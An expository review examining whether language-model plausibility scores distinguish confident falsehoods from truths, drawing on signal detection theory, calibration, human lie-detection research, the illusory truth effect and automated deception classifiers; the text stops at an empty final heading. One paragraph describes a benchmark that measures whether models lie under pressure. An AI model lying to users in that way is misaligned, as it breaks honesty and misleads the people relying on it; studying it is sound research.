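# Can a language model's plausibility judgment tell confident falsehoods from confident truths?

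## What a plausibility judgment is and how its accuracy is measured

A plausibility judgment is an estimate of how likely a piece of text is to be true. When asked about a claim, a large language model can give this estimate as a verdict, such as "probably true", or as a number between 0 and 1. People use these judgments to check facts, filter what other models write, or decide what deserves a closer look. These uses assume that the judgment depends on whether the claim is true, but it may instead depend on how well the claim is written.

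One claim about canals is "The Suez Canal has no locks, because the Mediterranean and the Red Sea stand at almost the same level." Another is "The Corinth Canal has two locks, because the Gulf of Corinth stands several metres above the Saronic Gulf." The Suez claim is true, but the Corinth claim is made up, since that canal runs at sea level from end to end and has no locks. Both sentences give a reason without hedging, and their grammar is almost the same.

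A judge, the person or model that has to decide, could use wording, stored knowledge or outside evidence to tell them apart. The wording helps very little here, though a writer who makes things up might leave traces in a longer text. Stored knowledge could be enough if the judge has read enough about canals. Far more people have written about Suez than about Corinth, so a model might well know the answer for Suez and guess for Corinth. Outside evidence, such as a map or a search, would settle both. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tests these last two sources in turn, first asking models to verify claims from stored knowledge alone and then adding documents. Judging without search or documents is called closed-book judging, and it accounts for most of the difficulty.

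"Plausible" is also a weaker word than "true". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) treats plausibility as the degree to which something is unsurprising in a given context. For example, if something is breathing, it is less surprising to learn that it is a dentist than that it is a thought. Everything that has happened is plausible in this sense, but so are many things that never happened, such as a Greek canal having two locks.

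Plausibility of this kind does not behave like a probability. It is plausible that a baby fits inside a shoebox and implausible that a person does, although every baby is a person. This breaks a rule that Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*: if the truth of one claim guarantees the truth of another, confidence in the first cannot exceed confidence in the second. By this rule, "The Corinth Canal has two locks because one gulf stands higher" cannot be more probable than "the Corinth Canal has locks", but it may be more convincing because it gives a reason. So when a model returns 0.8, the number might be a probability of truth or a measure of how unsurprising the text is.

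### Truth, honesty, fluency and confidence

The truth of a claim does not depend on whether its author believes it, but the author's honesty does. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) says that to lie is to make a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to take it as true. Someone who sincerely tells a friend that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied, even if no such weapons exist. The definition also does not require a lie to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is somewhere else, so he has lied, even though the man happens to be in the cemetery.

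*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) applies the same distinction to written text, treating factual accuracy and deceptive intent as independent. In one of its examples, a writer correctly describes the Colosseum as an ancient amphitheatre, then adds that their family owns a secret passage into it. The text as a whole is deceptive, but its opening sentence is true, so a label for the whole text can't be used as a label for each claim in it.

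If lying leaves traces in wording, an honest error should have none of them, because its author believed it. Knowledge of canals exposes the Corinth claim no matter who wrote it, but factual knowledge can't expose Ibbieta's lie, because his statement is true. A test that labels statements by their authors' beliefs therefore measures a different ability from one that labels them by an encyclopedia, even if the judge sees the same instructions in both.

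Honesty is harder to define when the author is a machine. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. It counts a false belief as an inaccuracy, and a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and is made so that someone will accept it. Applying these definitions requires some access to what the model would say in neutral conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) regards honesty as operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what a system assesses to be true. A judge who sees only a paragraph of machine-written text usually lacks that insight, and can assess whether the claims are true but hardly whether the author was sincere.

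Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, including its grammar, coherence and polish. A reader can rate it without checking any facts, and the Corinth sentence would score as well as the Suez one. Some researchers use "plausible" for roughly this property. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that judge answers about images, uses the word for how well an explanation reads as a rationale, whether or not its claims match the image.

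"Confidence" can mean the certainty that a text expresses. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this external certainty, the confidence an outside observer would infer from the words, and attributes much of it to modal verbs and adverbs. "Confidence" can also mean the plausibility score, which is the probability that the judge reports or that a researcher computes from the model. A judge can give the Corinth claim a score of 0.1 even though it is stated with full certainty, and can give 0.9 to a hesitant "I think the Suez Canal has no locks".

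Expressed certainty can be rated on its own scale. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model rate assertiveness from 0 to 1, with "This is certainly the case" above "This might be the case". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) prompts a model to rate the confidence in a sentence's tone without using outside knowledge. Another prompt in the same paper has the model rate how likely an assertion is to be true, judging only from the answer that contains it and paying special attention to hedges. This prompt also measures expressed certainty, although it is worded as a question about truth. Because the two requests are so similar, a model asked about truth could easily rate tone instead, and the resulting number would not show it.

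When a model writes an answer and then rates it, the two kinds of confidence can also belong to one model. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the uncertainty in a model's language should match its intrinsic uncertainty, roughly its tendency to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Even with a perfect match, the model would still make what they call "honest mistakes", where it is sure and wrong. When someone else wrote the text, there is no reason to expect the author's tone to match the judge's doubts.

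### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to accept

Researchers usually report a judge's performance as accuracy, the share of items the judge gets right. Accuracy mixes the judge's ability to tell true from false with its tendency to favor one answer. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, at which people do little better than chance, among the theory's applications.

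The theory supposes that each item produces some amount of evidence in the judge, here how true the claim seems. The judge accepts the claim if this amount exceeds a threshold, the criterion. True claims seem truer on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold lets some false claims through or shuts some true ones out. Two rates describe the outcome. The hit rate H is the share of true items that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false items that it accepts. Then:

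d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the normal (bell-shaped) curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a judge who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the judge leans toward "true".

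In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.00 and c is −0.50, which describes a capable judge who accepts somewhat too readily. Studies of lie detection sometimes count lies as the signal and "lie" as the positive response. Swapping the labels does not change d′ but reverses the sign of c, so it is worth checking which labels each paper uses before comparing results.

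Suppose a judge reads 100 true and 100 false claims in plain wording, then reads the same claims after an editor has removed every hedge and smoothed every sentence. The figures below are invented. The last row is for a second judge, who knows more about the subject and reads the plain versions.

| Case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
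| Plain wording | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 69% |
| Assured wording | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Plain wording, better-informed judge | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 84% |

The editor has made the judge accept 19 more false claims but also 15 more true ones, so accuracy has barely changed. The judge distinguishes true claims from false ones exactly as well as before, but accepts both more readily. The better-informed judge accepts the same number of true claims as the judge of the assured versions, so a study that tested only true claims could not show whether a judge was better informed or just more willing to accept claims.

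Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of false claims in the set. With the judge's d′ unchanged, the edited wording in this example raises accuracy from 69% to about 81% if one claim in ten is false, but lowers it to about 53% if nine in ten are false.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that tests of whether a model should act at all have the same problem, because one accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that fails to recognize the right occasion from one that recognizes it and holds back. The remedies also differ, since a badly placed criterion may need only a new threshold, while low discriminability calls for better knowledge or better evidence. Dong and colleagues also caution that c, when computed from yes/no labels, depends on the mix of examples in the test, so a value from one benchmark does not transfer to another. Comparing the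 same claims in two wordings, as in the table, avoids that problem.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve in both groups, with equal spread. If that assumption fails, d′ can shift when only the criterion has moved. This failure can be detected from graded ratings but not from yes/no answers alone. For this reason, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tests language models with a version that allows unequal spreads. The formula also gives no finite value when a judge accepts every true claim, because z(1) is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items in each group, which turns 100 out of 100 into 100.5 out of 101 and gives a z of about 2.6.

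### Ranking and calibration

A plausibility score is a number, so fixing one threshold throws information away. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses every threshold at once. The curve plots H against F as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, show that the area equals a chance that is easy to picture. Pick one true and one false item at random. With s for the score:

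AUROC = P(s(true) > s(false)) + ½ P(s(true) = s(false))

The second term counts a tie as half a success. If three true claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.8 and 0.3, the true claim scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This calculation doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed. When the assumptions behind d′ do hold, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to about 0.92.

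AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC. If assured writing added 0.1 to the score of every claim, AUROC would not change, but a user who accepts everything above 0.5 would accept more falsehoods. Cacioli also notes that two models with identical AUROC can have very different criteria. AUROC therefore measures discrimination, as d′ does, and c still needs to be reported separately.

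Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. A score is perfectly calibrated on a set of claims if, for every value p, a share p of the claims that received p are true. Researchers usually check this by sorting claims into bins by score and comparing each bin's mean score with its share of true claims. Expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

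A well-calibrated scorer may have no ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. Yona and colleagues give a simple example of good calibration without discrimination, in which a model always reports a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Similarly, suppose a scorer gives 0.6 to each of 100 claims, 60 true and 40 false, without reading them. All the claims fall into one bin, where the mean score and the share of true claims are both 0.6, so the calibration error is zero. Each of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a true and a false claim is a tie and counts as one half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

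A scorer can also separate true claims from false ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. One that gives 0.3 to every true claim and 0.2 to every false one has an AUROC of 1, but everything it scored 0.3 is true, and its calibration error on the same 100 claims is 0.5. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) treats discrimination and calibration as complementary properties of a confidence signal. For deciding which claims to distrust, this scorer is far better than the constant one, because a threshold of 0.25 identifies every false claim, while no threshold helps the constant scorer.

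As Matta and colleagues stress, calibration also depends on the set of claims being scored. On a collection in which only 20% of the claims are true, the same constant scorer is off by 40 percentage points. This matters in practice when people write falsehoods on purpose, because the share of false claims may then differ greatly from the share in the test set.

In these terms, the question is whether asking for a plausibility score raises d′, separating true from false claims better than the surface of the text allows, or whether assured writing only moves c. A positive d′ does not settle this, because tone and truth can be correlated in the test set. If the judge in the table sees the true claims in the assured version and the false ones in the plain version, H is 0.84 and F is 0.31, so d′ rises to 1.5 although the judge has not changed. If the versions are swapped, so that the false claims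 sound assured, as they would from someone writing to convince, d′ falls to 0.5. The comparison is informative only when true and false claims sound equally sure.

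## How well people tell lies from truths

Psychologists have tested people's ability to spot lies since at least 1941. In the usual experiment, some participants are told to lie or tell the truth, and others judge each message. Messages are therefore labelled by whether the speaker was lying, which can differ from whether the claim was false. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no special training, did not use a polygraph and did not already know the speaker. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of just under a minute. Overall, judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They classified 61% of truths correctly but only 47% of lies.

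With H at 0.61 and F at 0.53, discriminability (d′) is about 0.20 and the criterion (c) is about −0.18. These values are calculated here from the pooled rates and do not appear in the paper. Bond and DePaulo computed d′ separately for 207 samples and got a mean of .24. A d′ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, so a random truth would seem more honest than a random lie about 56% of the time.

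The paper also reports a "mean accuracy d of roughly .40", which is easy to mistake for d′. d′ divides by the spread in how honest different messages seem, while this d divides by the spread across judges. People believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a gap of 8 percentage points. If each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, luck alone spreads the judges' percentages with a standard deviation of about 17 points, which gives a d of roughly 0.47. With eighty of each, the spread from luck would shrink to under 6 points and d would pass 1.4, even though nobody had become better at spotting lies. Real judges also differ in how trusting they are, which widens the spread. Measured by d, lie detection is a larger effect than about 60% of those in social psychology, but that doesn't mean a person can reliably judge a single message.

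Judges' trust varies more across studies than their accuracy does. After Bond and DePaulo removed sampling error, the standard deviation across studies was 4.5 points for the percentage of correct judgments and 8.1 points for the percentage of messages believed. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to doubt more truths (r = −.53). Bond and DePaulo attribute most of the variation to the judges' response threshold.

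Most of these judges could see and hear the speaker, but a language model given the same statements gets only a transcript. Judges who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for video with sound. In experiments that compared media directly, people who read transcripts did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who heard the speaker.

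Two other results bear on persuasive writing, since writers have time to prepare and readers can't see their faces. People judged prepared messages slightly less accurately than spontaneous ones (d = −.14) and found them slightly more truthful. On silent video, judges believed 47% of speakers who had a strong motive to be believed, compared with 54% of those who didn't, but the motive had no effect on how honest speakers sounded.

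### Weak cues rather than wrong ones

People might score this low because they rely on the wrong cues. In 51 of the 58 countries in one survey, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. Alternatively, people might rely on roughly the right cues, but lying may barely change how anyone speaks. Training people to use better cues should help a lot if the first explanation is correct, but very little if the second is.

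Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations with a lens model, a method the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgments from uncertain cues. The model compares how strongly each cue correlates with actual lying and with being judged a liar. If people used the wrong cues, the two sets of correlations would be only weakly related. They correlated at .59 across 57 cues, and at .72 in the 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same study.

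Here are some of the cues. A negative value means that more of the cue goes with less lying or fewer judgments of lying.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Plausibility of the story | −.47 | −.11 |
| Sounding uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Amount of detail | −.37 | −.20 |
| Logical structure | −.34 | −.16 |
| Looking away | .28 | .05 |

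People judging whether someone is lying mostly interpret cues in the right direction, but give them far too much weight. On average, a cue was almost three times as strongly related to judgments of lying as to lying itself. Hartwig and Bond found no statistically reliable sign of lying that people mistook for a sign of honesty. Looking away mattered less to judgments than the survey answers suggest, so people seem to have poor insight into what influences their judgments.

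A final analysis combined several cues at once. It expresses accuracy, as a correlation between judged and actual lying, as a product of three numbers:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The first number is how well a set of cues predicts who is lying, and the second is how well cues predict whom judges will call a liar. The third is how closely the two predictions agree. If they agreed perfectly, accuracy would rise only from .21 to about .23. A judge who also followed the cues with perfect consistency would reach .36, the most these cues allow.

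Hartwig and Bond did not measure the .93 directly. They calculated it by dividing .21 by the other two numbers, assuming that whatever the cues miss about lying is unrelated to whatever they miss about judgments. In a footnote they relax that assumption, using values from other fields, and the match falls to between .73 and .86. Even if the match is .73, making it perfect would raise accuracy only to about .27. Weak cues therefore remain the main obstacle, though the evidence against the idea that people rely on the wrong cues is weaker than .93 suggests.

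People treat an implausible story as one of the strongest signs of a lie, but across nine studies liars' stories were only slightly less plausible than truthful ones (a correlation of −.11 between plausibility and lying). Competence is an even worse guide, because it has the strongest link with being believed and almost none with honesty.

Outside the laboratory, confident language may even be a sign that a message is less reliable. *The Confidence–Quality Mismatch* analyzes over 20 million posts on eight social media platforms and reports that posts in more confident language are more likely to link to low-quality news sites and get more engagement. The quality of a site is only a rough measure of whether a particular post is true, and the study is observational. In Hartwig and Bond's data, uncertainty was a weak sign of lying, so trusting confident speakers would help slightly there but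 would probably mislead readers on social media.

Plausibility becomes more useful when the judge has facts to compare a story with. Hartwig and Bond describe a mock theft in which every participant touched a briefcase and some then stole a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found fingerprints, thieves and innocent participants both gave plausible explanations, and judges could not tell them apart. When interviewers asked about the briefcase before mentioning the fingerprints, thieves often denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence. Bond and DePaulo note a similar pattern in daily life. When people recall how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behavior. They mention physical evidence or third parties, and the discovery often came days or months after the lie.

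Experience doesn't help much, as one would expect if the cues are weak. In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors judged the same messages as lay people. Bond and DePaulo found a difference of d = −.025, which slightly favors the lay people but is indistinguishable from zero. Across the wider set of studies, professionals were a little more suspicious, believing 52% of messages compared with 56% for lay people. Natural talent seems to matter no more than experience, since Hartwig and Bond report that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect deceit. Researchers occasionally report accuracy of 70% or more, but Bond and DePaulo think chance explains most such results. The sample averages they collected ranged from 31% to 73%, and larger studies usually came closer to the overall mean.

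### When a judge's confidence is informative

Even a poor judge of lies would be useful if they knew which of their verdicts to trust. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of .04 between accuracy and confidence, which was not significantly different from zero. More confident judges did tend to believe more messages, honest or not. In signal detection terms, confidence was related to the criterion (how readily judges believed a message) but almost unrelated to discriminability (how well they told lies from truths). However, judges felt surer when rating truths than when rating lies.

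Studies of news have found more favorable results. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, showed 503 Americans ten true and ten false headlines. Participants said whether each headline was true, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers also measured general confidence by asking participants to identify six blurry images and estimate how many they had got right. This task was so hard that the estimates were unrelated to actual performance.

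People who were generally more confident were worse at distinguishing true from false headlines, but this result did not replicate in a second sample of 498. Greater confidence in a specific answer was associated with better discernment in both samples. In the first, a one-standard-deviation increase in this confidence was associated with about nine percentage points more belief in true headlines, while the statistical model's coefficients sum to almost no change for false ones. In the second, greater confidence was also associated with less belief in false headlines.

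The findings may conflict with those of DePaulo and colleagues partly because the two studies compared different things. DePaulo and colleagues correlated confidence with accuracy across judges, which mostly helps in deciding which people to trust, while Banerjee and colleagues examined which of a person's answers to trust. Someone can be a mediocre judge overall and still know when they are guessing.

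People may also use what they already know to judge headlines. A reader may know something relevant about a vaccine or a president, but usually knows nothing about how a stranger spent last weekend. If this knowledge helps, people should judge news much better than strangers' stories, and the advantage should shrink when the news is too recent for anyone to know about it.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, provides evidence on both predictions. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, with a d of 1.12. The closest figure for lie detection is Bond and DePaulo's .40, rather than the d′ of 0.20. Even this comparison is loose because the studies use different scales and spreads, but the gap is large. Three of the articles took headlines from news sites as they appeared,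 before participants could have seen a published correction. In these studies, people told true news from false less well and leaned toward belief, whereas in the full set they leaned slightly toward doubt.

Both predictions hold, but neither result separates the effect of knowledge from other causes. Most of the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and fact-checkers may choose stories that are conspicuously false. Pfänder and Altay point out that false news tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news, so a reader could judge headlines well from tone and content without knowing the facts. Fresh headlines are also harder to label correctly, and mistaken labels make readers look less accurate than they are. Source reputation is a less likely explanation, since showing readers a headline's source did not significantly affect their discernment.

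Knowledge should help people less when news is ambiguous. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* describes an experiment in which Banerjee and colleagues asked people to judge such news and rate their confidence, and let them pay for more information. Participants' confidence often had little to do with whether they were right, but the more confident they were, the less they looked for more information. This fits the idea that confidence indicates accuracy only when the judge has relevant knowledge. The experiment did not measure what participants already knew, so a lack of knowledge is a likely but unestablished explanation for the weak link between confidence and accuracy.

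### The presumption of honesty

People believe more than half of what experimenters show them. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume a message is honest without considering whether it might be a lie. They consider that possibility only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to deceive or a conflict with facts they know. This truth bias doesn't depend on whether the message is honest. Levine regards the default as useful because most statements are honest, and examining every one would make communication slow and laborious.

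Bond and DePaulo observe that an experiment may understate this default because it forces people to consider a question they would rarely ask themselves in daily life. Another reason they offer for the bias is that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie, because that means calling someone a liar. Judges believed 65% of messages when they were the speaker's conversation partners, compared with about 56% when they watched the speaker talk to someone else, but the partners were no more accurate.

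Since people recognize truths more often than lies, their accuracy depends on how many lies they face. With Bond and DePaulo's rates:

accuracy = 0.61 × share of truths + 0.47 × share of lies

Suppose someone judges 100 messages, and compare them with a second person who believes everything.

| Lies among 100 messages | Typical judge | Person who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
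| 50 | 54% | 50% |
| 90 | 48% | 10% |

When lies are rare, someone who believes every message makes far fewer mistakes than someone who judges each one with ordinary human skill. This is a good argument for believing people by default, though measuring the percentage of correct judgments gives a missed fraud the same weight as an unfair accusation. A judge's "lie" verdicts also become less reliable as lies become rarer.

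Experiments support the straight-line relation between accuracy and the share of lies. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied that share in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest messages (average r = .61), both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

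In *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, Burgoon objects that the formula describes the results without explaining them. This seems right about the arithmetic, because the line slopes the same way for any judge who does better on truths than on lies, whatever the reason. The formula also assumes that people are equally trusting in every setting. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, and add that liars who can choose when to lie should choose trusting targets.

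Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with the adaptive lie detector account in *Lie–truth judgments*. On the adaptive account, people combine whatever information they have, including how often people lie in that situation. They lean toward belief because honesty is common, not because belief is a fixed default. The two theories predict much the same behavior in most experiments. News is harder for truth-default theory to explain, since Pfänder and Altay's participants leaned toward doubt. A supporter of the theory could reply that being asked to check headlines gives people a reason for suspicion. On the adaptive account, many people's distrust of the media is enough to explain the doubt.

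People's lean toward judging news true or false also depends on whether it favors their political side. Participants were much more skeptical of headlines that went against their politics (a difference of 0.78 standard deviations), but they distinguished true from false about equally well whether or not the headlines fit their politics.

### Repetition and ease of reading

A statement can also seem true because the reader has seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared on all three occasions. Their average rating on a seven-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the statements that students saw only once did not change.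 Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements.

In *The Truth About the Truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies of how repetition affects whether people believe a statement. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones (d = .49) and truer than they had rated the same statements the first time (d = .39). Repetition therefore seems to affect belief about as much as honesty does. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people judged honest messages more truthful than lies by a similar amount (d = .40), although the figures are based on different standard deviations.

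The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

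Wording has a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) compared unfamiliar rhyming sayings with versions that had the same meaning but didn't rhyme. Participants rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behavior. The difference shrank when the researchers told participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content, so people can partly correct for style once someone points it out.

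How easily people process a statement is a reasonable guide to its truth where true statements circulate more widely than false ones. But if a campaign repeats only its falsehoods, they gain credibility that the corresponding truths do not, and people get worse at telling the two apart. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People who could name the kilt when asked did not always use that knowledge when they rated the sentence.

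## What classifiers and language models find in the wording of lies

People put too much weight on weak cues and apply them inconsistently. A computer program can count the same features in every text and learn from thousands of examples how much weight to give each one. It should therefore do better than people, and it might do better still if wording contains cues that people never noticed.

### How a deception classifier works

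A deception classifier is a program trained to sort texts into honest and deceptive ones. Researchers start with statements they know or assume to be truths or lies, and turn each one into numbers called features. The simplest features are counts of words in categories such as first-person pronouns, negative emotions or references to place. Researchers can also count individual words and phrases. Newer systems use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

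The researchers then fit a model that gives each feature a weight. Logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, adds up the weighted features to get a score s and converts it into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the fitted score, with invented weights, is s = 2 − 0.2 × (first-person words) − 0.3 × (words for time and place), with both counted per hundred words. A review with eight first-person words and five words for time and place gets s = −1.1, or a 25% probability of deception. A review with three first-person words and two words for time and place gets s = 0.8, or 69%. The calculation uses no information about whether the hotel exists or the writer stayed there.

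Finally, the researchers test the model on texts it has not seen. Usually they hold back part of the same collection, or split the collection into, say, ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Both procedures prevent the model from succeeding by memorizing texts, but it can still use some peculiarity that runs through the whole collection, which only a test on a different collection can expose.

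Psychological theories suggest which features to count. Reality monitoring holds that accounts of real experiences contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones. The verifiability approach holds that liars avoid details that someone could check. Cognitive load theories hold that lying takes mental effort, so liars write shorter, simpler sentences. Other theorists expect liars to distance themselves from what they write by using "I" less often, although Velutharambath and colleagues cite cross-cultural studies in which liars from collectivist cultures used it more.

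These theories mostly concern accounts of something the author did, saw or felt. Someone who writes that the Corinth Canal has two locks isn't describing a remembered event, whether or not they believe the claim, so reality monitoring gives little reason to expect their belief to affect the wording.

### An average of 74%

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of this research and found 289 reports describing 6,136 models. The pooled accuracy of 3,653 of those models was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for a set with equal numbers of truths and lies. If a classifier with that accuracy errs equally often on truths and lies, its d′ is about 1.3, compared with about 0.2 for people. This conversion is this report's own calculation.

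Loconte and colleagues set their result beside earlier estimates for other methods. The first row comes from Bond and DePaulo.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without special methods | 54% |
| Single cues that a program counts with a dictionary | 55.2% |
| Amount of verifiable detail | 59.7% |
| Experts coding the content of a statement by hand | 70% |
| Interviews designed to make lying harder | 71% |
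| Trained classifiers | 74.4% |

Loconte and colleagues suggest that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75% accuracy, because quite different methods end up in that range. The agreement is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. The estimates come from different statements, and researchers often tested the manual methods on the same cases they had used to set them up, which makes a method look better than it is.

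More sophisticated models have added little accuracy. Replacing word categories with embeddings raised predicted accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, scored 3.5 points above simple statistical models such as logistic regression. Large language models scored 1.2 points below the simple models, but researchers had mostly prompted them rather than trained them on labelled lies, so the result reflects how well prompting works more than what such models could learn. The review's searches ended in March 2025, so it leaves out more recent models.

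If texts contained a strong but complicated trace of lying, models that represent language better should have found more of it. The gains may be small because the trace is weak, or because many of the labels are wrong, which would limit any model's measured accuracy.

Loconte and colleagues emphasize how researchers label statements as lies or truths. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements that the researchers could verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 110, researchers relied on participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed, with little control over what they made up. In 75 reports, researchers inferred who was lying from evidence such as court decisions or the opinions of human raters. A classifier trained on raters' opinions may learn what people find suspicious, which is a poor guide to who is lying.

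The source of the texts also matters. The review's statistical model predicts 80.5% accuracy for statements from online experiments but only 62.0% for statements from offline ones, though with an interval from 45% to 76%. Online experiments usually supply more training texts, which may explain some of the gap. Testing on a different dataset lowers predicted accuracy by 4.7 points, from 81.1% to 76.4%. (These figures are higher than 74.4% because they average over sets in which one class outnumbers the other.)

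The loss of 4.7 points may understate the problem, because only 24% of the 6,136 models were tested on a new dataset, and the new dataset may closely resemble the old one, as when both contain reviews. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance when the kind of lie changed, for example from false opinions to false accounts of the speaker's plans. The adjusted figures are also rough. For the weakest kind of label, the same statistical model predicts 12.8% accuracy, far worse than guessing, because almost all those labels come from one type of source and the model can't separate the effect of the label from that of the source.

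### Fake reviews and the people who write them

One collection of hotel reviews from 2011 appears in 74 of the 289 reports. It contains 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and similar sites, and 800 fake ones that researchers paid crowd workers to write. Lying is therefore confounded with who wrote the review, because every fake review comes from a paid worker following instructions and every genuine one comes from someone who chose to post. Paid workers might write differently from travelers even when they are honest, so a classifier could do very well by recognizing crowd workers, without having learned anything about lies. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the same workers also write honest reviews of hotels where they had stayed.

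Miah and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, provide some evidence that fake reviews resemble one another. For each review, they retrieved the ten most similar labelled reviews. When the review was fake, about seven of the ten were also fake, compared with five in an even mix. The same search found no such clustering in courtroom testimony or in a set of statements about friends. They also fine-tuned language models (trained them further on labelled examples). The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 92% on the hotel reviews but only 58% on the statements about friends.

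In the friends collection, participants described people they liked or disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, so truths and lies came from the same kind of speaker. The gap between 92% and 58% is consistent with the model having mostly learned to recognize the source of the reviews, but doesn't prove it. Inventing a hotel stay differs from pretending to like someone, and the invented stays may contain more clues. The hotel collection is also larger, with 1,600 texts against 320.

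### Lies that look like honest arguments

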